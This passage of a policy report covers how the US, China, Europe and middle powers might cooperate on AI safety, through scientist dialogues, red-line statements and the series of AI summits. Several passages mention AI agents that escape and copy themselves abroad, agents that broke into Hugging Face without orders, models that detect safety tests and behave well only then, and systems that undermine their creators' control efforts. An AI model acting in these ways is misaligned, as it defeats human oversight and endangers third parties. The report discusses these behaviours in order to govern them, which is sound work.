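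In September 2026, representatives of the Chinese and EU economic and social councils met in Hangzhou. The councils are advisory bodies that include employers, workers and civil society, and none of the participants could commit a government. A European delegate, Vasco De Mello, said no country could manage the risks of AI alone or close its borders to them, according to *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026), from a Chinese state news site. Miao Wei, a Chinese political adviser, called for joint police work against cross-border crimes that use AI. The participants also discussed jobs and social security, the councils' usual business.

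France and Britain have dealt with China separately. Britain invited China to discuss frontier AI at Bletchley Park in 2023. When Xi visited Paris in May 2024, France and China issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance, and France secured China's interest in attending the summit that France held the following February. These contacts led to declarations and attendance, but neither country gained anything like the incident channel that Washington and Beijing later announced.

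### What European law adds

The EU's main asset in such talks is the AI Act. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, wherever the companies are based. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

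American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe owe the European Commission the same kind of information. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has comparable information about the other country's companies. The Commission must protect business secrets, so it couldn't simply pass an American company's test results to China. But it could tell both governments which tests had proved useful, or which kinds of incident companies kept failing to report.

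The Act also defines a serious incident, which the US-China texts do not. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Chinese and American officials could start from this definition, but it depends on harm that has already happened. If an agent escaped from a laboratory and copied itself onto foreign servers but had not yet damaged anything, the event might not qualify, even though a warning would be most useful at that point.

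The Act also does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it offers little help with the Lima commitment or with autonomous weapons. And by postponing the rules for high-risk systems, the EU gave companies and foreign governments reason to think that it might change other rules under pressure too.

### Middle powers as go-betweens

Middle powers have enough money, expertise or diplomatic reach to matter, but not enough to lead in AI. They base their case for a role on market size as well as diplomacy. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador, argued at the UN in September that countries outside the largest AI powers could combine their markets to influence developers. Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, had made a similar argument in New Delhi in February, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI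 Safety Coordination* (2026).

Countries could gain influence over AI developers by acting together, but only if they agree on a common standard. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $20 million a year in each of ten countries, and independent safety testing would cost it $50 million a year. If only one country demanded the tests, the developer would lose $30 million a year there and would probably leave. If all ten accepted the same tests, it would still make $150 million a year, so it would stay. If the ten demanded different tests, each costing $50 million a year, it would lose money in every country and leave them all.

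Several groups of countries have tried to form such a bloc. On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories were 22 leaders from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China. The signatories called for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed certain capability thresholds.

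In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, then proposed a smaller measure, a voluntary pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses across borders. It would begin with shared categories and a secure way to report, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Including near misses would help with cases where an AI agent has escaped but not yet caused harm. Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow but set no timetable.

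The third attempt involved companies directly. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that ended with the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing warnings would help.

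Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The text sets no common limit on acceptable risk. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Even so, nine governments got written promises from two of the leading American developers without needing Washington's signature. This gives them real influence, but only over companies that choose to sign.

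Acting as a go-between for governments is different from influencing companies, because it requires access to both sides and some independence from each. Kazakhstan has a stronger claim to access than most of Europe. It joined Pax Silica in June, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev attended the opening of the Shanghai conference in July and signed the Norwegian-Finnish call in September. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica in June, which makes it harder for them to present themselves to Beijing as neutral.

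Europe's independence from American companies is also limited. After Washington held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a joint statement in November about relying too heavily on a few digital providers. Norway will make frontier safety its main priority when it chairs the group's digital cooperation in 2027, but it will be asking for safeguards on systems the region mostly buys from abroad.

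This dependence also weakens the market argument. In the example above, the ten countries can make the developer pay for testing only if it believes they would do without its model. A threat to do so becomes less believable as hospitals, banks and ministries come to rely on AI. Some firms are already turning to Chinese models where American ones are unavailable or too expensive. An alternative supplier gives a government more bargaining power with American companies, but the government may come to depend on that supplier instead. A European developer such as France's Mistral could help if its models were good enough for the most important work.

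By the panel's figures, even if every large AI supercomputer outside the United States and China were in Europe, Europe would have about a tenth of the world total by computing power. It can't expect to win American or Chinese restraint by offering to slow its own frontier development, because neither country would gain much in return.

Small states have played useful roles without such power. Finland hosted the opening round of the American-Soviet talks on strategic arms in 1969, when the two sides wanted to meet somewhere outside both alliances. It had no missiles to trade and did not persuade either side to cut its own. Washington and Beijing have agreed on a direct channel and their ministers already meet regularly, so they need a definition written by a third party more than they need a messenger.

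Middle powers could supply a shared way to classify AI incidents. Singapore's pilot could show within a year or so which categories officials from different countries apply in the same way. The misuse, malfunction and systemic risk categories used in international safety reports already appear in Chinese AI law, which makes agreement on terms more plausible. If Washington or Beijing shared warnings, middle powers could also pass them on to countries outside the US-China channel. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said in New Delhi that small states can't dictate rules for systems made elsewhere, but she compared AI safety to aviation, where testing and simulation determine how far apart aircraft must be on a runway. An airline will accept a safe distance worked out in another country if the evidence is good. If the United States or China sends officials to Singapore's pilot, it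 will become clearer whether the two would also accept findings from another country.

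## The case for starting with scientists

American and Chinese officials held no formal talks on AI between May 2024 and September 2026. In that time, scientists from the two countries met in Venice, in Shanghai and twice in Singapore, and produced a joint text at each meeting. People who favour unofficial talks conclude that experts should talk first when politics prevents governments from talking.

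Some advocates of starting with scientists want experts to prepare official talks, while others hope expert meetings can replace official talks that never happen. Preparation is easier to defend. Ryan Hass said on a Brookings podcast in July 2026 that the Geneva round of 2024 was "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. Experts who had met for years could have warned both sides of the mismatch. But experts can't staff an incident line or make a company test its models. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), a student research project in Geneva, surveyed specialists, who trusted researchers and civil society groups most but thought these groups had too little power to shape the outcome. The project treats informal diplomacy as a step towards binding rules, not a substitute for them.

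### From a private room to an official text

The process starts in private. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers to keep secret who said what and to run the meeting as a joint inquiry rather than a negotiation. An American engineer can then admit that a safeguard failed, and a Chinese engineer can say the same happened in Beijing, without either government admitting anything. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, told Hass that governments keep "total deniability" over the results.

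The participants then try to agree on a description of the problem. Yoshua Bengio offered one at a meeting at UN headquarters in September 2026, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*. He said serious danger arises when an AI system has a goal nobody intended, enough capability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it act. Two governments may disagree about how likely that combination is, but their experts can study each part separately. They could compare ways of cutting a test model off from the internet, for instance, without first agreeing on whether AI will ever escape human control.

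Each group then takes the shared description home to advise its government. Edelman argues that officials need this help because they have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or "50-page studies" of every question. Guest and colleagues add that a public summary can show each side that the other's experts are worried too. In the stag hunt, a government chooses caution only if it expects its rival to do the same, so knowing this could lead it to choose caution.

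Official adoption is the hardest step, because both governments have to accept the advice. Suppose experts have a 30% chance of persuading each one. If the decisions were unrelated, both governments would adopt the proposal 9% of the time. A joint text can improve the odds, because each government knows that the other has received the same advice. If persuading one government raised the chance of persuading the other to 60%, both would adopt the proposal 18% of the time. Experts would still fail 82% of the time, so a few ignored statements don't prove that the method is useless.

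The political scientist Peter Haas supplied the theory behind these steps in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Haas argued that such networks gain influence when leaders face a technical problem and are unsure what their own interests are.

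Haas's best-known case is the plan that Mediterranean countries adopted in 1975 to reduce pollution of the sea. Marine scientists advised their governments, and some took jobs in the new environment ministries. Haas found that the countries where these scientists gained the most influence became the plan's strongest supporters. On this account, experts need a position inside government as well as a convincing argument.

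AI researchers fit the definition only partly. Those who attend safety dialogues share a goal and broadly the same values, but the field as a whole disagrees about causes. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has dismissed fears that AI will destroy humanity. Standards of evidence are also unsettled, because a model that detects a safety test may behave well only during the test, a problem marine biologists didn't face when measuring mercury in fish.

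### Pugwash and the nuclear precedent

Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). His account begins with strategists and scientists in the United States, many of them at Harvard, MIT and RAND. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, they worked out how two enemies could share an interest in avoiding war.

Their theory implied that a country with missile defences good enough to stop most of a damaged enemy's retaliation would have more reason to strike first, and that the enemy would build more missiles to get through. Several members of the group joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and the theory gradually entered American policy, but Soviet leaders resisted it. When President Lyndon Johnson's team urged limits on missile defences at a summit in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin objected that defences save lives. Five years later, the Anti-Ballistic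 Missile Treaty restricted each country to two defensive sites.

Adler argued that American experts had passed the theory to their Soviet counterparts in the meantime, partly through the Pugwash conferences. These began in 1957, when 22 scientists from 10 countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, according to New America's *To achieve global AI cooperation we need multidisciplinary dialogues*. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defence. Matthew Evangelista, who used Soviet sources for *Unarmed Forces* (1999), also credits such contacts with helping to change Soviet thinking.

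Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, goes further and credits Pugwash with influence on the partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the missile defence treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He co-founded the institute that hosted AI scientists in Venice, so he has an interest in the comparison. The Pugwash conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders, but the prize doesn't prove that they influenced these treaties.

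The main doubt is whether the Pugwash meetings caused the change in Soviet policy. The Soviet defences around Moscow were expensive and unreliable, and in 1969 the US Senate narrowly let an American system go ahead, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. Soviet scientists also needed official permission to attend Pugwash, so those who accepted American arguments may have been reporting a policy change that had already begun in Moscow.

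The nuclear test ban talks show that scientists can influence what governments offer each other but can't always settle the political dispute. In 1962 the American and Soviet governments disagreed about how to detect underground tests, because Moscow saw foreign inspectors as spies. At that year's Pugwash conference in London, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, unmanned seismic stations that the host country could not secretly tamper with. Within months Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year. Washington wanted at least seven inspections, and the negotiations stalled. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

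Many AI scientists are also taking a different approach from the one Adler describes. The American group in his history won over its own government first, and its ideas then spread to the other side. The AI dialogues began by seeking agreement between countries, and their American participants have had much less influence in Washington than Kennedy's advisers did.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

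The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest equivalent to Pugwash for AI. Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Bengio; Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who has also won the Turing Award; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs the series.

| Meeting | Some of the participants | Main requests |
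|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | The four conveners, Max Tegmark of MIT, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, red lines that trigger a shutdown, a global network of safety institutions |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Hinton, Fu Ying, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research | Five red lines, with access to world markets only for countries whose rules meet a global standard |
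| Venice, September 2024 | Former Irish president Mary Robinson, researchers from Anthropic and Zhipu AI | Emergency agreements that include incident reporting, proof of safety before release, funds for research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton, Fu Ying, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, experts from a Chinese government research academy | Safety testing before release and monitoring afterwards, red lines that others can verify, systems that are safe by design |

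The Oxford group asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and governments to fund safety research in the same proportion, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). That was a large demand, given that leading AI experts warned that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety (University of Oxford, 2024). The target in the official Venice text is "a significant fraction" of research spending, although the version that Gardels printed kept the target of a third.

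The Beijing meeting produced the best-known proposal. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
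- carry out cyber attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended, found "remarkable agreement" on these lines, Silicon UK reported. Applying them is harder. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without orders. Whether they crossed the line on cyber attacks depends on what counts as "equivalent harm", and the statement names nobody to decide that. The line on self-improvement is also hard to apply, because developers now use AI to automate much of their own safety work, and a human may approve each change without understanding it.

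IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which scientists agreed on in Venice, proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below a threshold would need only light testing. For models above it, developers would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to persuade the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. The statement also calls for countries to cooperate on safety separately from their rivalry over capabilities.

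By the Shanghai meeting, the concern about deception had become more immediate. The signatories declared that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' account of the series. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* says the organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026. No statement or public report from such a meeting had appeared by early December.

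The Venice and Shanghai groups both wanted an international body to oversee these measures. In October 2026 about 400 researchers called for one that could enforce safety standards (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). More names may impress governments, but Washington's rejection of such a body remains the obstacle, as it was in 2024.

### The Singapore Consensus

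Singapore's government took a less ambitious approach and asked scientists which research questions mattered most. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference that April, which built on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences attended. They sorted the research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

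A second conference, in May 2026, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in a personal capacity. They included staff of Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and officials or government researchers from Britain, China, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea. This mix makes the exchange closer to Track 1.5 than to strict Track 2. No US government body appears in the list of contributors.

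The Singapore group looked for topics on which progress by one country would also make the others safer. Casper and Mindermann note that companies and countries compete to build more capable models but often share an interest in research on managing the risks, at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. They estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and users can remove an open model's safeguards. A method that permanently removed knowledge of how to make a pathogen from open models, for example, would protect both Americans and Chinese, whichever country invented it.

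For the same reason, tests for models that can detect when they are being tested ranked near the top of the list. Matt Sheehan suggested that subject for the official US-China talks, and diplomats who want a first technical topic can find a research plan for it in the Singapore text. The 2026 revision also added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people should be able to interrupt an agent and trace what it did, and describes how the United States, China, Singapore and the EU approach each one.

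Agreement on research doesn't commit anyone to use the results. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that developers lack strong enough incentives to adopt them. This is a problem for the theory of expert networks, which works best when leaders don't know what to do. If a company knows how to contain an AI agent but skips that work so it can release the agent sooner, another scientific meeting will not help much.

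### From an expert statement to an official one

The Oxford group's call for a global network of AI safety institutions is the easiest of its proposals to trace. The scientists met on 18–20 October 2023 and published their statement on 31 October, the day before Britain opened its summit at Bletchley Park. Seven months later, ten countries and the EU endorsed cooperation among such institutes in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, experts from nine countries and the EU were due to begin work as a network in San Francisco that November.

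Governments were already moving towards these institutes before the scientists published anything. Britain set up a taskforce on frontier AI in the spring of 2023 and announced on 26 October that it would become a permanent institute. Bengio sat on the taskforce's advisory board, so he may have influenced British policy directly rather than through the Oxford meeting. The scientists themselves wrote in Venice that states had established the institutes "thanks to these summits". The official network also left out China, although the purpose of the dialogue was to bring Chinese and Western scientists together.

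Similar wording is also weak evidence that scientists influenced governments. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the Oxford statement alongside the declaration that 28 countries issued at Bletchley Park, and both raise problems of control. But the declaration came out only a day after the Oxford statement, so diplomats had probably drafted most of it already.

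Zhipu AI offers a better case for influence. Its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. In May, at the Seoul summit, Zhipu was the only Chinese firm among the first 16 companies to promise that they would define risks too severe to accept. Its executive had endorsed the idea with Western scientists before the firm endorsed it in front of governments. This doesn't prove influence, since Zhipu may have wanted the publicity or a friendlier reception abroad.

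Incident reporting may be a more recent example of scientists influencing policy. The Venice group asked for it in September 2024, and two years later the United States, through Scott Bessent, proposed a notification system to China. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for cooperation on cyber security and crisis management. But the Lawfare proposal for a US-China channel came out three months before the Venice statement, and the attack on Hugging Face gave officials a more obvious reason to act. No published document connects Bessent's proposal to either the Lawfare proposal or the Venice statement.

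*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, makes a stronger claim, that the Oxford and Beijing texts "informed" later official negotiations. It cites *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), which says only that the dialogues complemented official efforts. Saad Siddiqui, that paper's first author, works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues. Fynn Heide, who co-founded the Forum, also helped to write the guide by Guest and colleagues. Insiders know the most about these meetings, but they also have reason to judge them favorably.

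Because the private meetings are deniable, there is little independent evidence of their influence. A minister who takes an idea from one doesn't have to say so, and may have good reason not to. Historians could reconstruct some of Pugwash's influence decades later from archives and memoirs. For AI, a quicker test would be whether governments bring these experts into official talks. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models, which the Singapore contributors have spent two years discussing. If some of those contributors joined the delegations, there would be a visible connection between the private talks and the official ones.

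### Objections to relying on experts

Critics can fairly complain that a small group does much of the talking. Eight of the 14 members of the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus had signed at least one IDAIS statement, so agreement between the two series is weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than it seems. Organisers also choose people who will agree. Guest and colleagues advise inviting participants who are keen to improve AI safety, which makes meetings productive but also makes "remarkable agreement" less surprising.

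Widening the agenda exposes more disagreement. Participants at a 2025 meeting in Athens discussed seven areas for red lines, including lethal autonomous weapons and human rights, which the Beijing list leaves out. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) acknowledges that not everyone fully supported the specific proposals. Supporters of small groups can reply that scientists don't need to represent humanity to compare ways to contain a model. That is a good defence of technical work but a poor defence of proposals about which countries may sell AI abroad, such as the one in the Beijing statement.

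The circle is also unbalanced in its access to governments. After the Beijing and Shanghai sessions, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. The organisers reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". Their accounts of the four meetings mention no similar session with senior American officials. An expert channel that reaches one capital much better than the other can't do the job that Adler described.

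Chinese participants may also be unable to speak independently of the state. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the 2024 meeting, receives government money and develops AI models. Guest and colleagues accept that such ties can limit what Chinese experts say and affect how foreigners interpret it. They point out that Soviet scientists at Pugwash were also closer to their government than American scientists were to theirs.

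For diplomacy, those ties are partly an advantage. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* quotes a report that took the presence of Chinese officials in Beijing as a sign of tacit endorsement. When researchers from a government academy sign a warning about deceptive AI, as they did in Shanghai, foreigners learn at least that Chinese authorities will tolerate the warning, but not whether the researchers would have gone further if they could. American participants should therefore treat such a statement as evidence about what Chinese authorities accept, and look to published experiments for evidence about the risk.

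Visa rules and security laws make it harder for scientists to meet. No IDAIS meeting has taken place in the United States. In 2020 Washington barred entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that it believed were helping China's military. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, without defining them clearly. A Chinese engineer can't be sure that it's legal to describe a failed safety test at a meeting abroad. Americans face risks too, because colleagues or officials may see them as helping an adversary or running their own foreign policy.

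Guest and colleagues suggest meeting in countries such as Singapore or Switzerland and inviting people from elsewhere, so that the event looks less like a private US-China negotiation. A neutral venue solves the visa problem, but the legal problem remains because only governments can give researchers written permission to discuss particular subjects, as Xiao Qian's request for safer exchanges implies. Expert talks can go ahead without official talks, but the participants still need some protection from their governments.

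Funders can shape the agenda by deciding which meetings happen, even without dictating the final text. The Safe AI Forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It takes no money from companies' AI laboratories, which removes one conflict of interest. But an organisation created to prevent catastrophe will naturally hold meetings about catastrophe, and a government more worried about jobs or surveillance may feel that it had no say in choosing the topic.

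The agenda may also reflect tactics. In the survey by Ebner and colleagues, specialists ranked military use as the most severe AI risk, yet the Beijing red lines do not mention autonomous weapons. Guest and colleagues recommend avoiding military applications because discussing them encourages participants to think about winning. That may be sensible for a meeting of computer scientists, but it leaves the uses of AI most likely to start a war to other dialogues. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks cover military AI, with former officials and security specialists who know more than computer scientists about how armed forces use models but less about how the models work.

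## Whether summits bring rival governments closer

Scientists can meet for years without any government having to respond. Summits bring some of the same scientists together with ministers and company heads for a couple of days, and governments need to produce little more than a joint text. Supporters of summits therefore see them as a low-risk place for rivals to talk. American and Chinese ministers can both accept a third country's invitation without either side appearing to have asked for the meeting.

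If this is right, we would expect both powers to keep attending, and to agree on more about safety than they would without meeting. Governments have held four of these summits. The signatures in the table come from the official texts: the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Paris statement on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

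| Summit | Host's aim | Place of safety | US, China, UK and EU | Lasting product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | To have the leading powers recognise the risks of frontier AI, and to make Britain a leader in governing it | The main subject | All attended and joined the declaration | The mandate for the International AI Safety Report |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | To build on Bletchley and add innovation and inclusivity | One of three priorities | All attended. The US, UK and EU joined the leaders' and ministers' texts; China joined neither | Safety pledges by companies, and a plan for a network of AI safety institutes |
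| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | To promote sustainable AI in the public interest, and French industry with it | One short paragraph | All attended. China and the EU signed; the US and UK did not | A platform for public-interest AI |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | To spread the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries | A short passage on "secure and trusted AI" | All took part and endorsed the declaration | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools and methods |

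### Inviting China to Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted his country to lead on AI governance, which would have been hard without China. Members of his own party objected to inviting China to the AI summit. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked him to reconsider, arguing that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*. The Independent reported that Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought the government's attitude to China "smells of appeasement". Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

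China's attendance at the summit was uncertain. Washington had tightened its chip controls two weeks earlier, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reported that Beijing had accepted the invitation but seemed to be leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute.

In the end Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, attended. On the first day he and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, spoke on the same stage and both called for cooperation, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). Their governments, 26 others and the EU joined a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. No later summit text that both powers joined contains a warning as plain as this.

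The second day was more awkward. Britain held a smaller meeting for what it called like-minded governments and did not list China among them. Wu attended anyway, his ministry disclosed the next day, but he was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph (Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*). At the meeting, governments and companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). China did not back the agreement and declined to explain why.

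Sunak told reporters that events had proved wrong both the people who wanted to exclude China and those who thought it would never agree to anything. That is true of the declaration, but the more practical agreement did not include China. Truss's prediction is still untested, because the declaration contained almost no commitments that China could break. The Institute for Government judged in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that the summit had achieved its aims, "albeit narrow ones".

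The episode also suggests that summits carry some risk. They require few commitments, but everyone can see who attended and who signed. Sunak was criticised for the invitation before the summit began, and Britain then avoided being photographed with the guest it had invited.

### Seoul: companies sign what governments do not

The Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024, a week after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first AI talks. MLex (2024) reported that China sent a representative to the ministers' session but joined none of the agreements. This suggests that contact in one place does not make agreement easier in another.

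China's absence from the leaders' declaration is no surprise, because the declaration was a text for ten countries and the EU and included a promise to protect "democratic values". Its absence from the ministers' statement is harder to explain, because that text did not contain the phrase and had the support of 27 countries, from Saudi Arabia to Rwanda. The statement contained more detail on safety than anything the summits have produced since. Ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, for example if it could meaningfully help a non-state group obtain a chemical or biological weapon, or could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to share testing methods through their safety institutes. Beijing may not have wanted to sign up to methods that other governments' institutes were developing,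 but it gave no reason.

American and Chinese companies signed the same text. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu. Others joined later, bringing the total to 20. The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and say what they would do if a model's risks reached a threshold. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each was to publish a safety framework explaining this before the next summit, in France.

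### Two refusals in Paris

The title of the February 2025 summit no longer included the word "safety". France, which chaired the meeting with India, wanted "scientific foundations, solutions and standards for more sustainable AI", according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit*. The closing statement covers access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. Its only paragraph on trust and safety includes praise for the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and a promise of further work on information integrity and transparency, but no thresholds for severe risk.

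China signed the statement, which favours open models and warns against concentrated markets. Both positions suit Chinese developers better than the largest American ones. EU member states voted unanimously to endorse the text on 6 February, before the summit opened, as the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records. The official list of signatories has 60 names, including the EU and the African Union Commission, though some news reports counted 64.

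The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could "kill a transformative industry" (Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*). He also said that partnering with "authoritarian" regimes "never pays off in the long term", which Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* took as a jibe at China. A British spokesperson complained that the declaration offered too little of practical use on global governance, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to the new American administration, but it did not give that as a reason.

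The people most concerned about safety were unhappy too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", and Stuart Russell thought it had turned from risk to "commercial opportunities". A commentary in The Straits Times argued that the French set the overall tone, but that American pressure was the main reason talk of risk and governance ended up in side rooms.

### New Delhi, and what is settled about Geneva

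The next host, India, named its summit after AI's impact and organised it around seven themes, such as skills, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources. The New Delhi declaration does not use the word "safety". Its closest passage, on "security in AI systems", recommends technical solutions, suitable policies and "industry-led voluntary measures".

All four governments in the table endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The Indian embassy lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries when the text came out, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later counted 91 countries and organisations, so some governments probably joined after its release.

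The United States could return because the New Delhi Declaration respects national sovereignty, promotes growth, and describes almost everything as voluntary. China could support it for its emphasis on development. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described a week of heavy investment but few binding commitments, and some who had hoped for a real change in global governance left with mixed feelings.

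Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026) names Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the Swiss government's delegate. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

The agenda is less settled. When the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the summit in February, he wanted it to focus on international law and on building common global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The August announcement does not mention international law. Its two priorities are prosperity through AI and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. That at least brings back the word "safe", and the vaguer wording may make it easier for the United States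 to attend.

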